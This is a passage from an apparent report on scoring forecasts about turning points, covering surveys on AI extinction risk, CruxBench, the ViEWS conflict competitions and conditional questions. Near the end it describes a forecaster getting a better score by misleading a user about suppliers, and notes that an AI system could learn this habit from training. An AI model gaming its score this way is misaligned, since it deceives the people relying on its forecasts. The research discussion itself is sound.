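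The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the team used these quick forecasts to help choose a shorter list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes per question on 13 of the new questions and ten of the most popular AI questions from Metaculus and another platform, Manifold. For each, they estimated the probability of the event and the probability of extinction if it happened.

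McCaslin and colleagues measured the uncertainty each answer would remove as a percentage of the entropy of the person's current forecast, which is the maximum it could remove. Without this scaling, every question would have a tiny value for someone who thought extinction very unlikely.

Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = .025). Among those resolving later, the new ones were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10). Nine of the 13 new questions were more informative than all ten popular ones.

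| Question | Average percentage of maximum |
|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over 1 million people by 2050 and the global response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, their savings or other basic activities by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 1.68% |
| OpenAI announces that it has solved the main problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027 (popular question) | 0.28% |
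| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet before 2030 (popular question) | 0.27% |

McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that the popular questions were easy to beat, because platforms don't select questions for what they reveal about extinction. The new questions resolving by 2030 also removed only about 1.2% of the uncertainty on average, so even a good set of near-term indicators would have left these forecasters almost as unsure as before.

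One person can strongly affect the average of eight people's scores. The question about AI shutting people out scored 25% of the maximum for one respondent, and without that person its average would have been about 0.5%. The respondent gave the scenario a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%, which implies that the scenario accounted for half of the extinction risk they saw. No difference between individual questions was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

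The experts put the risk of extinction at 17% on average, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The question they found most informative was whether the world would still lack an aligned, human-level AI system in 2070. It scored 14.7% for them and 0.37% for the superforecasters. Each expert question had only four to six respondents, so chance may explain much of the gap. But information that would change one adviser's mind may barely change another's, so an evaluator should ask the people who will make the decision.

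### Do people update as they say they will?

These scores depend on what people say they would believe later, and the study gives some reason to doubt those predictions. Two months before the main survey, the same superforecasters had rated most of the questions in the one-minute round. For questions resolving by 2030, the correlation between their two sets of value-of-information ratings was 0.03. For later questions it was 0.99, but a few very high ratings can produce that, and the correlations for most individual questions were between 0.1 and 0.4. Some of the change is understandable, since people had more time in the main survey and the team had reworded a few questions.

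The group's average estimate of extinction risk also rose, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, because two superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates. None of the indicators had happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that events in those months or the exercise of thinking through scenarios may have caused the change.

Whether an event raises or lowers a forecast can depend on the scenario. The experts thought extinction would be 1.9 times as likely if AI systems shut many people out of basic activities. A reader objected that such a warning might prompt governments to act and so reduce the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that a similar group in a related study expected to lower its estimate if AI killed many people or caused great damage, mostly because governments might then act.

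McCaslin and colleagues propose surveying participants again as questions resolve, starting in 2030. An evaluator whose indicators resolve within weeks can check much sooner by recording how each person says they would update their beliefs and comparing that with what they believe afterwards. These checks cover only the outcome that occurs, and conditional forecasts are hard to grade for the same reason.

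### Questions that would settle a disagreement

Two advisers who disagree may want a question whose answer would reduce their disagreement. Value of discrimination measures how much of a reduction they should expect. McCaslin and colleagues measure disagreement by how much each adviser would gain in expected log score by adopting the other's probability if the other were right. They then subtract the disagreement expected after the answer from the current disagreement.

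Suppose the manufacturer's finance director gives the supplier a 2% chance of bankruptcy and the purchasing manager gives it 20%. Both would raise their estimates to 41% if the supplier missed a payment and lower them to 1% if it paid on time. They disagree only because the director thinks a missed payment has a 2.5% chance and the manager thinks it has a 47.5% chance. Learning whether the supplier paid on time would therefore bring them to the same estimate.

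Now suppose both give a missed payment a 20% chance. The director would move to 8% if it happened and 0.5% if it did not, while the manager would move to 40% or 15%. Their expected disagreement would rise from 0.45 to 0.54 nats, even though both would learn something from the answer. If two people give consistent forecasts and agree on the indicator's probability, the value of discrimination cannot be positive, however they would update. Someone looking for a question to settle a dispute should therefore start with events to which the two sides assign different probabilities.

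*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes a different measure for a group, the evidence ratio. It is the gap between the group's average forecasts if the indicator event happens and if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread of forecasts in each case. A question scores well if its answer would change the group's forecasts a lot and leave its members in close agreement. But the ratio doesn't account for how likely the indicator event is, so a question about an event that almost certainly won't happen can score very well.

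### Reciprocal scoring

Nobody can check in time whether a question asked today was informative about 2100. Reciprocal scoring still gives people a reason to judge this carefully. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two independent teams. Each forecaster predicts the other team's median forecast and earns a larger prize for a smaller squared error.

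The method depends on what forecasters expect of each other. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all answer 0 without any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once they all settle on one of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that at least one participant always does the serious work, and expect serious work to lead everyone to the same answer, their best choice is to do it too.

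Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomized experiment on questions that did resolve. Forecasters scored this way were about as accurate as those scored with a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than people with no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used reciprocal scoring to rank 13 US policies by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

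The method has known weaknesses. A forecaster who thinks the other team is biased can do better by copying the bias, and has a reason to leave out private information that the other team is unlikely to have. Karger, Monrad and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

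Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using reciprocal scoring to judge questions as well as forecasts, with each team predicting how informative the other will find a question. They warn that agreement between teams may only reflect shared misconceptions. They also predict that policymakers would change their views faster after seeing forecasts on better questions, and suggest a randomized trial to test this.

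### Questions written by AI systems

The conditional trees study required more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, which is a good reason to automate the work. AI systems can already write large numbers of clear questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used AI research agents to write 1,499 questions and resolve them several months later. They estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous, a higher rate than on Metaculus, and that the system resolved about 95% correctly.

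They also had an agent write three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions, and found that forecasts improved when a system worked through the subquestions first. However, the subquestion research came at least two days after the research on the main questions, so newer information may explain some of the improvement.

Good Judgment is more critical of AI-written questions. In its own trials, AI systems wrote questions that relied on nonexistent data, had ambiguous resolution rules or missed the political context that would make them useful. In *$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, the company predicts that superforecasters would respond to such questions with many requests for clarification. Good Judgment also has a commercial stake, but its criticism may still be fair for complex topics.

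A clear question can also be useless. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems could write informative questions. The researchers gave eight language models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles about each. For each Polymarket question, each model wrote one new question that should resolve within a set window of up to 30 days. Another AI system determined the new question's answer and when it became known. The researchers then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before that time with its average price in the 24 hours after.

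Only one answer to each question comes true, so the researchers cannot calculate the value of a single question. Instead, they measure how far the price moved using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, whose expected value equals the uncertainty removed. In the supplier example, the divergence would be 0.211 nats after a missed payment and 0.025 nats after a payment on time. Their probability-weighted average is 0.0625 nats, the same as before. Averaging the divergence over many questions therefore estimates how informative a model's questions are, if prices are accurate probabilities and the answers caused the price changes.

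| Source of the question | Average score (bits) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 |
| The other five models | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| A random time in the window | 0.007 |
| The largest price move in the window, found in hindsight | 0.129 |

On this scale, the missed payment would score 0.090 bits. Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for testing eight models. The hindsight figure is not a realistic target, because many large price moves are surprises. The researchers tested models on past events to get enough resolved questions, which limited their use of the newest models.

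A question's wording made a large difference to its score. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre in October 2025, traders in one market bet on whether any would be returned by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 generated a question about whether police would identify or arrest a suspect, which scored 0.135 bits when they arrested two. DeepSeek-V3.1 generated one about whether police would arrest and charge someone. Charges came four days later, after the market price had moved, and that question scored 0.002 bits.

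The method sometimes rewards a question's timing more than its insight. Four models each scored 0.502 bits on a market about whether the K-pop group NewJeans would perform again in 2025, because their questions all resolved when the group announced its return. One of those questions asked only whether the members would make a public statement about their plans.

Dai and colleagues also checked whether the answers helped other forecasters. Three language models forecast the original market questions with and without the answer to a generated question. Answers to Claude Opus 4.6's questions improved the forecasters' average Brier score from 0.198 to 0.176. Across the eight question writers, the correlation between the CruxBench score and the forecasters' accuracy was 0.65, which could be due to chance with so few models.

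An evaluator could ask AI systems to judge each other's questions by reciprocal scoring, but their agreement would be weak evidence. Different models tended to write similar questions about the same market, so they may share blind spots. CruxBench also provides little evidence about rare turning points, because it leaves out windows in which the price stayed within 10 percentage points of 0% or 100%.

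### Unlikely indicators

Both kinds of value of information give little weight to unlikely indicators. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the example of a Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo, which would greatly raise the risk of human extinction but is extremely unlikely. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are much more likely, but would barely change the risk. They advise question writers to look for events between these extremes.

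This advice is sensible when attention is scarce, but following it can mean missing an indicator of unusually large losses. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of a war that would raise the supplier's chance of bankruptcy to 90%. Learning whether the war will happen removes only 0.0018 nats of uncertainty, about 0.5% of the maximum. For a manufacturer that could lose 5, the expected gain is 0.0035. But if the war also cut off every other supplier, a bankruptcy might cost 500. The expected gain would then be about 0.45, provided the spare stock still prevented the loss. The uncertainty removed would be the same, because it doesn't depend on how much a bankruptcy costs.

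An unlikely indicator can still score well if the larger event is also unlikely and mostly happens through it, as it did for the respondent who gave one scenario a 0.5% chance. But the score is only as reliable as the probability estimate. If the war had a 1% chance instead of 0.1%, the answer would remove about ten times as much uncertainty, and few forecasters can show that they can distinguish the two.

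The interviews for the conditional trees study asked for events with at least a 10% chance, so they were likely to miss such indicators. A user who faces very large losses should keep a separate list of these indicators, ranked by how much loss an early warning would prevent if the event happened. An AI forecaster can easily recheck the list every day, and the user can decide in advance what to do if one of the probabilities rises.

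## Writing and scoring questions about turning points

A user with a list of worrying indicators still has to turn each one into a question that someone can grade. "Will the fighting get out of hand?" is too vague, because two people can look at the same month of fighting and disagree on the answer. An evaluator who decides afterwards what counted as a turning point can make almost any forecaster look good.

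### From a worry to a question

Suppose an aid agency works in a province where fighting has killed 20 to 40 people a month for the past year. The agency would evacuate its staff if the fighting escalated and reopen clinics if it died down. Before anyone makes a forecast, the evaluator should:

1. Name the quantity and the source that will report it, such as monthly deaths as counted by the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research project. If the source revises its figures, say which version counts.
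2. Fix the rule for a break. Here, escalation could mean a month with at least 100 deaths.
3. Record the baseline. If deaths reached 100 in 50 of 500 past half-years in similar provinces, the baseline for the next six months is 10%.
4. Choose the cases using only what people knew on the day of the forecast, for example every province with 20 to 40 deaths a month over the past year.
5. Keep all of those cases in the results, including the ones where nothing changes.

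The limit should lie well outside ordinary variation, because with a limit of 45 deaths, one bad week could count as a turning point. Requiring two bad months in a row would remove most blips but delay the answer by a month.

The last two steps guard against the forecaster's dilemma, since a set that contains only escalations rewards a forecaster who always predicts escalation. A milder version arises when researchers remove some of the calm cases. HCSS's *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction* describes a dataset of 9,736 monthly observations of pairs of countries, from 1995 to 2014. The researchers discarded peaceful months until they made up half the cases, and 830 of the cases were onsets of conflict.

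Training on equal numbers of breaks and calm cases helps a model learn from rare events, but testing on the same mix overstates how reliable its warnings are. Suppose a model warns before 80% of breaks and in 10% of calm cases. In a test set split evenly between the two, a break follows 89% of its warnings. If breaks make up 2% of real cases, a break will follow only 14% of its warnings. An evaluator who kept every break but only one in fifty calm cases can correct for this by counting each calm case fifty times.

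### Three forms of question

The evaluator can ask whether the province will cross the limit by a deadline, when it will cross it, or how much the fighting will change. A set of questions for the aid agency, with forecasts due on 30 June, might look like this:

| Form | Question | Baseline | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold by a date | Will any month from July to December have at least 100 deaths? | 10% | Brier score, or a beta score for users with low thresholds |
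| Date of onset | Which month will be the first with at least 100 deaths, if any is? | 1.7% for each month, 90% for none | Ranked probability score |
| Direction of change | Will December's deaths be at least double June's, at most half, or in between? | Shares in similar provinces | Brier score summed over the three answers |
| Size of change | How many deaths will there be in December? | The province's last 12 monthly counts | CRPS, with extra weight on levels of 100 and above |

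The threshold question is the easiest to grade and fits a yes-or-no action, but it ignores timing. Suppose deaths first reach 100 in September. One forecaster gave October a 60% chance and "none" 40%, while another gave December 60% and "none" 40%. Both forecasts imply a 60% chance that deaths reach 100, so they get the same Brier score on the threshold question.

The ranked probability score does distinguish the two forecasters. It is the sum of monthly Brier scores, each for the forecast probability that the break will have come by the end of that month. The October forecaster scores 1.48, the December forecaster 3.16 and the baseline 3.43 (lower is better). A log score on the exact month would be infinitely bad for both forecasters, because both gave September zero probability.

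Questions that ask for the date of a peak work badly, because nobody can recognize a peak until the numbers have fallen. In a contest to forecast the US flu season, the median of a combined forecast put the peak too late and approached the actual date only after the peak had passed, according to Metaculus' *FluSight Challenge 2023/24 Winners*. Asking about the onset instead, defined by a fixed threshold, avoids this problem.

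The forecast probability of an event by a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without the event. If the risk is constant and the chance of escalation over six months is 10%, then after three months without escalation, the chance for the remaining three is about 5%. A forecaster who stays at 10% has in effect doubled their estimate of the monthly risk. An evaluator who wants forecasts that are comparable over time can ask each week whether escalation will occur in the next 90 days.

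Questions about size and direction are the most informative, but their scores depend heavily on a few extreme cases, as they did in the conflict-forecasting competitions described below.

### Forecasting the start of the monsoon

Indian farmers who rely on rain need to know when the monsoon will arrive, because seed sown after a few early showers can die if a dry spell follows. In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's local arrival, up to four weeks ahead. The forecasts drew on two AI weather models, Google's NeuralGCM and ECMWF's AIFS.

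University of Chicago researchers and their collaborators tested how well AI models predict monsoon onset. They defined onset to suit sowing decisions, as a wet spell not soon followed by a long dry spell. They tested the models on years outside the training data, compared the forecasts with historical onset dates, and scored both single dates and probabilities. The better models were more accurate than the historical record weeks in advance. In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early and then stalled for weeks, and the forecasts predicted the pause.

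That pause is only one event, so the tests on past years are stronger evidence of skill. Neither shows how much the farmers gained. Measuring that would require comparing farmers who received forecasts with similar farmers who did not.

The baseline for an onset date needs updating as the season goes on. Suppose the monsoon has historically arrived in one of five weeks, with chances of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If it hasn't arrived after two weeks, these figures alone put the chance for the third week at 40/70, or 57%. A system that forecasts 57% has added nothing, although it would look skillful compared with the original 40%.

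### Predicting a break and noticing one

A warning that arrives after a break has begun can still be useful, since official figures often lag by months. But detecting a break takes a different skill from predicting one, and an evaluator who mixes the two will credit a system with foresight when it has only picked up a break already in the news. For each case, the evaluator should record when the break began and when the public could first have known, and separately score forecasts made before and after each date.

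Yi, Mehra and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Regime Shift Detection Using Unstructured Data*, tested whether a language model could notice when US monetary policy had changed course. The model read each pair of consecutive minutes from the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee from 2010 to 2024, and the researchers compared its judgments with a list of 26 verified shifts. It found 77% of the shifts, and 87% of its alarms were correct, which corresponds to 20 shifts found and three false alarms. The best method that used only market and economic data found 65%, and 71% of its alarms were correct.

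Combining the two kinds of evidence raised the share of shifts found to 88% in the best version, but lowered the share of alarms that were correct to 77%. Yi and colleagues report that the most common delay was zero days. However, their combined method checks each shift the language model proposes by comparing market data from the 90 days before and after it. The method can therefore date a shift to the right day, but a user would have had to wait three months for confirmation. The minutes also describe the policy changes openly, so a good result here is little evidence of whether a language model could have predicted them.

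### Scoring warnings over time

An advisor that runs every day may warn many times about the same danger. Before scoring the advisor, the evaluator has to decide how long a warning lasts, how much lead time the user needs and how to count repeats. Yi and colleagues merge alarms that fall within 14 days of each other and keep the earliest.

For the aid agency, the rules might be as follows. A warning lasts 60 days and is a hit if a break occurs 7 to 60 days after it, because the agency needs a week to evacuate. Further warnings during those 60 days do not count and do not extend the first one. A break without a timely warning is a miss.

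Suppose breaks occur on days 100 and 300 of a year, and the advisor warns on days 10, 20, 75, 90, 200, 296 and 310.

| Warning | Result |
|---|---|
| Day 10 (repeated on day 20) | False alarm |
| Day 75 (repeated on day 90) | Hit, with a lead time of 25 days |
| Day 200 | False alarm |
| Day 296 | Too late to act on, so the second break is a miss |
| Day 310 | Notices a break that has already begun |

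The advisor has one hit, one miss and two false alarms. If the evaluator had counted every warning separately and ignored the week needed to evacuate, the advisor would have three correct warnings and no missed breaks.

Repeats don't extend a warning, because otherwise an advisor could warn every day of the year and earn two hits with no false alarms. Even with this rule, the evaluator should report the share of days under warning, since random warnings covering 30% of days will catch about 30% of breaks. The evaluator should also report the number of misses next to the average lead time. That average covers only hits, so an advisor can improve it by missing every break that is hard to see early.

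If a warning starts whenever the probability rises above a threshold, small movements can trigger warnings repeatedly. For a user with a 10% threshold, a forecast that alternates daily between 9% and 11% would trigger a new warning every other day. The evaluator can prevent this by ending a warning only when the probability falls well below the threshold, for example to 5%.

Daily forecasts also make the evidence seem larger than it is. Sixty forecasts made before one war all concern the same event, so any estimate of uncertainty should treat them as one case.

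### Time-weighted scores

Forecasting tournaments have a related problem, because people can choose when to start forecasting. The usual method averages a person's Brier score over the days they had a forecast, so people score better if they wait until the answer is nearly clear.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, proposed a time-weighted Brier score to correct this and tested it on 498 questions and 9,694 forecasters from a four-year geopolitical tournament. The score is

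Σ w(t) × (f(t) − o)² / Σ w(t)

Here f(t) is the forecast on day t, o is the outcome and w(t) is the weight on that day. The recommended version uses w(t) = t. A day without a forecast counts as a forecast of 50%.

Suppose a question is open for 100 days and resolves yes. Xenia says 80% from the first day, and Yusuf says 95% but only from day 91. The usual method gives Xenia 0.04 and Yusuf 0.0025, so Yusuf wins by waiting. The time-weighted score gives Xenia 0.04 and Yusuf 0.20.

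Xenia wins because of the 50% rule. The weights work against her because they rise as the deadline approaches. With equal weights and the same 50% rule, Yusuf would have scored 0.23. Schuler and colleagues chose rising weights because forecasting usually gets easier with time, which they think makes late errors less excusable. They also argue that someone who is right early and wrong late was probably lucky.

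This may be reasonable for identifying talented people, but it can misjudge an advisor. Suppose one forecaster says 90% for the first 50 days and 30% for the rest, while another does the reverse. If the event happens, the first gets a worse score (0.37) than the second (0.13), yet the first would have been far more useful to an agency that had to decide by day 50. When an advisor has a known user, the evaluator can give weight only to the days on which that user could still act.

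In the tournament data, the rising weights made almost no difference. The regression coefficient between the time-weighted scores and the equally weighted scores with the 50% rule was 0.99. The coefficients between the usual Brier score and the alternatives were only 0.63 to 0.69, so nearly all of the change came from how the scores treated missing days. Missing days matter much less for AI forecasters, which can answer every question every day. If some days are missing, the baseline is a better substitute than 50% for questions about turning points. Otherwise, a forecaster's score improves a lot just from entering the base rate on the first day.

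Any average over time can also reward forecasters for overstating the probability of an event if questions close as soon as the event happens. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening this year and, if it happens, will happen on day 100. The first day's forecast counts for 1/100 of the score if the event happens but only 1/365 if it doesn't. The forecaster's best report on the first day is then 16% rather than 5%, by the formula for outcome-dependent weights given earlier. The evaluator can prevent this by always averaging over the full year and counting the days after the event as zero error for everyone.

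### Do language models update on news?

A forecasting system that starts with the base rate can still be useful if it responds to early signs of change. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, designed a test of this called EvolveCast. They took yes-or-no questions from Metaculus that had at least 100 forecasts, and used new comments as a sign that news had arrived. For each comment, they searched for articles from the preceding week and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave 1,613 pairs, each made up of a question and a news item.

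Six small open models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, answered each question with and without the news. The researchers checked whether each model's forecast moved in the same direction as the Metaculus crowd's (up, down or not at all). The best model agreed with the crowd 35% of the time. When the researchers asked only for the direction instead of probabilities, the highest agreement was 49%. Giving the larger models all the news since the question opened, instead of just the latest item, made them agree with the crowd less often.

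The 35% figure probably understates how much the models understood. They had to give their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, but the researchers counted even the smallest movement by the crowd as a change. The scale could not record a move from 60% to 65%, which Yuan and colleagues use as an example of a sensible update. The models are also far weaker than the systems that now match professional forecasters, so the result doesn't measure the ability of current advisors.

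The design is still worth reusing with better models and a finer scale. Yuan and colleagues compare forecasts with the crowd because a sensible update can look wrong when an unlikely event happens. But the crowd may revise its forecasts too little at turning points, as economists did before recessions. With enough resolved questions, an evaluator can also check whether the news improved the model's average log score. If forecasts keep moving in the same direction after the news, the first update was probably too small.

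### The ViEWS competitions

The Violence Early-Warning System (ViEWS), a project of researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, has run two competitions that show how hard it is to reward forecasts of change. *Lessons from an escalation prediction competition* (Hegre, Vesco and Colaresi, 2022) describes the first, which had 15 international teams. They predicted how the number of deaths from state-based conflict in African countries, and in grid cells about 55 km wide, would change two to seven months ahead. The teams submitted one set of forecasts, for October 2020 to March 2021, before that period began. Another set covered 2017 to 2019.

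The target was the change in the logarithm of monthly deaths:

y = ln(deaths in the target month + 1) − ln(deaths in the latest known month + 1)

A value of zero means no change, and a doubling from a high level gives a value of about 0.69. Each team gave a single number for y and no probabilities.

The organizers had announced mean squared error as one measure, but they worried that it would not show whether a model could distinguish escalation from de-escalation. They therefore also created a score called TADDA ("targeted absolute distance with direction augmentation"), which adds a penalty to the absolute error when the forecast and the outcome are on opposite sides of a tolerance band around zero. The penalty is the distance from the forecast to the edge of the band, which covers changes of up to about 5%, or 0.048 on the log scale.

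For example, if a team forecasts 0.5 and the outcome is −0.3, its score is 0.8 plus a penalty of 0.452, or 1.252. A forecast of zero would have received a lower, and therefore better, score of 0.3.

At the country level, no team's model beat a forecast of no change in any country on this score. The independent committee that judged the competition therefore relied mainly on squared error.

*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (Bracher, Rüter and colleagues, 2023) explains why scoring by absolute error can favor forecasts of no change. Absolute error rewards a forecaster for reporting the median, the value that the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. In the 2017–2019 country data, 72% of the changes in deaths were exactly zero, so the median was often zero too. A forecaster who sees a 45% chance that deaths will rise tenfold, and otherwise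 expects no change, gets the best expected score by forecasting no change.

The penalty makes this worse because it can apply only to forecasts outside the band, so forecasting zero before a massacre adds no penalty to the score. Even a forecaster who is more than 50% sure of a rise should often report exactly 0.048, the edge of the band, and go higher only when the chance of a rise passes a second limit between 50% and 67%.

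In an example by Bracher and colleagues, a forecaster is 62% sure that deaths will rise by more than 5%, with a mean forecast of 0.167. Reporting that mean gives an expected TADDA score of 0.219, where lower is better. Reporting zero gives 0.216, and the best possible report, 0.060, gives 0.200. Most teams were at a disadvantage under TADDA because they had built their models to minimize squared error, which rewards reporting the mean.

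The researchers checked this on real data with a very simple model that treats a country's death counts in the last nine months as equally likely values for the future. They used this one set of probabilities to derive forecasts suited to each score.

| Forecast for 2017–2019 | Mean squared error | TADDA |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.800 | 0.374 |
| ViEWS ensemble, a weighted combination of models | 0.559 | 0.385 |
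| Simple model, reporting the mean | 0.575 | 0.382 |
| Simple model, reporting the best value for TADDA | 0.662 | 0.363 |

The last two rows are based on the same beliefs about the future, but which one ranks higher depends on the score. The forecasts suited to TADDA beat "no change", but 79% of them were exactly zero. By squared error, the ensemble was clearly better than predicting no change, so the competition did not show that changes in violence are unpredictable.

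The organizers also tried a second version of TADDA that penalizes a forecast of no change when a change occurs. Bracher and colleagues show that it has a similar flaw. If deaths will either rise or stay the same, the forecast with the best expected score is the edge of the band whenever the chance of a rise is between one third and two thirds, so a user would see the same forecast for very different risks.

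Bracher and colleagues suggested two remedies. Evaluators could score the predicted size with squared or absolute error and the probability of an increase separately with the Brier score. Alternatively, forecasters could give full probability distributions, which evaluators can grade directly with proper scores.

The second competition asked for a range of possible death counts instead of a single number. Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024), in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, explain that a single number is least informative just before violence erupts in a quiet place, when the most likely outcome is still no deaths. An average of 1.2 deaths could describe a place where one or two people die every month, or one with a 1% chance of 120 deaths. Thirteen teams submitted 24 models, with forecasts for each month from July 2024 to June 2025 and for the years 2018 to 2023.

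The main score was the CRPS, supplemented by a log score and an interval score. The log score used 11 ranges of deaths, from zero to over 1,000. The organizers added a small probability to every range in each forecast to avoid infinite penalties. They acknowledge that grouping the counts makes this score improper. The interval score rewards a narrow 90% interval but penalizes outcomes outside it.

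The interval score works badly for turning points because it ignores risks too small to move the ends of the interval. The top of a 90% interval is the level that the forecaster gives a 5% chance of exceeding. If a quiet country has a 4% chance of a war with 500 deaths a month, an honest forecaster's interval runs from zero to zero, and so does the interval of someone who sees no risk. The honest forecaster does only slightly better on the CRPS, with an expected score of 19.2 instead of 20.

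Hegre and colleagues also published the scores of several simple benchmarks. These are the country-level averages for 2018–2023, where lower is better:

| Benchmark | CRPS | Log score on ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Zero deaths everywhere | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| The latest known month continues | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| The country's last 12 months | 49.36 | 0.65 |
| All countries' last 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 |

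"No change" had the worst CRPS here, mostly because of a single year. Its forecasts for 2023 projected the deaths of October 2022 forward and scored 679, while forecasting zero scored 54. A forecast of zero scores the average number of deaths, so "no change" must have predicted far too many. Using the latest month as the baseline may therefore make a mediocre system look excellent, and a baseline drawn from the last 12 months is harder to beat.

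Even that benchmark failed when new wars began. In 2022, the year of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it scored 124.0, worse than both forecasting zero deaths everywhere (121.0) and forecasting from the 20-year global record (120.3). A few large wars dominate the CRPS because it is measured in deaths, so a model's six-year average depends heavily on one or two of them.

In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe one of the grid-level entries, a system that first estimates the chance of any deaths in a cell and then the likely number if there are some. It beat the benchmarks on nearly every measure, but by tiny margins, because fewer than 0.4% of the monthly grid-cell observations in the training data had any deaths. They added simulated errors to forecasts to see how the scores responded, and concluded that the small margins probably reflect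 large differences in quality.

They also ranked the models country by country. The benchmarks did better in countries without violence, and the new models clearly did better in country-years where violence occurred. The second comparison selects cases by outcome, so the forecaster's dilemma applies to it.

Mittermaier and colleagues note that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when violence will start. Most of their predictive power comes from data on past conflict, which changes little in the months before a new war. An aid agency could therefore use such a system to decide where to keep supplies, but should check how well it has predicted onset dates before relying on it to decide when to evacuate.

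## Asking and grading conditional questions

An aid agency deciding when to evacuate needs to know how likely fighting is to escalate, how much safer its staff would be if they left, and how many patients would then go without treatment. AI systems will answer any number of "what if we do X?" questions like the last two. Alexander reports that three forecasting companies, FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic, offer this as a feature. Prediction markets have been slower to do so, partly because they must refund every bet when the condition doesn't come true.

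A conditional question asks how likely an event is given that another event happens, which is what someone watching for signs of trouble needs to know. Someone choosing an action needs answers to interventional questions, which ask what would follow if someone took a stated action. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2017 argument by Tetlock and two colleagues that questions conditional on a policy matter most to decision-makers, but nobody can resolve them in the real world. Evaluators can grade such questions in some cases, though every method has drawbacks.

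### Only one branch happens

The manufacturer's advisor gave its supplier a 34% chance of bankruptcy if it missed a payment in June and a 4% chance if it paid on time. If the supplier pays on time, the evaluator can grade the 4% forecast, but not the 34% forecast or the difference between the two. When the condition is an action, the user most needs to know that difference.

Graders usually drop forecasts whose condition didn't come true and average the scores of the rest. This takes many questions. If each condition has a 10% chance of coming true, and each outcome then has a 5% chance, 1,000 questions will produce about 100 scored forecasts, and the outcome will occur in about five of them. The scored forecasts also aren't a random sample, because they cover only the actions people took.

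A joint question, such as whether the supplier will miss the payment and also go bankrupt, always resolves. But its Brier score barely registers errors in the conditional forecast. Suppose the missed payment has a 20% chance and the advisor gives a 10% chance of bankruptcy after it instead of the correct 34%. The joint forecast is then 2% instead of 6.8%, which adds only 0.0023 to the expected score. Grading the conditional forecast whenever a payment is missed adds 0.2 × 0.24² = 0.0115 on average, five times as much. Scoring all four combinations of payment and bankruptcy with the log score avoids this weakness, because

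ln P(missed and bankrupt) = ln P(missed) + ln P(bankrupt if missed)

The error in the conditional forecast therefore counts in full whenever the condition comes true.

Both branches happen when someone takes an action in some places but not others. Suppose a health ministry has 200 clinics and randomly picks 100 to send patients text-message reminders. An advisor can forecast attendance with and without reminders, and the evaluator can compare each forecast with average attendance in the matching group of clinics. This is the best real-world test of interventional forecasts, but it suits only actions that are cheap, repeatable and ethical to assign at random. For wars and elections, researchers can run both branches only in simulated worlds.

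### Forecasts that decide the action

When a user chooses an action based on a forecast, the forecaster can sometimes score better by misleading them. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) explains this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). The version here uses different numbers.

Suppose a company needs an order filled urgently and will use whichever of two suppliers, Alder or Birch, has the better forecast. Alder has a 60% chance of delivering on time, and Birch has a 10% chance.

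| Forecasts | Company uses | Chance of delivery on time | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: Alder 60%, Birch 10% | Alder | 60% | 0.24 |
| Misleading: Alder 5%, Birch 10% | Birch | 10% | 0.09 |

The misleading forecaster gets a much better score because the company never uses Alder and never discovers that the 5% was false. An honest forecaster's expected Brier score is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain, whether good or bad. A forecaster can therefore improve its score by steering the user toward the more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores fail in general when forecasts can influence the action, even if they affect the outcome only through that action.

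An AI system could acquire this habit without any plan to deceive if its developers trained it on scores from decisions that its own forecasts had influenced. The problem doesn't arise when nobody acts on the forecasts, as is the case with most benchmarks.

#### Choosing at random

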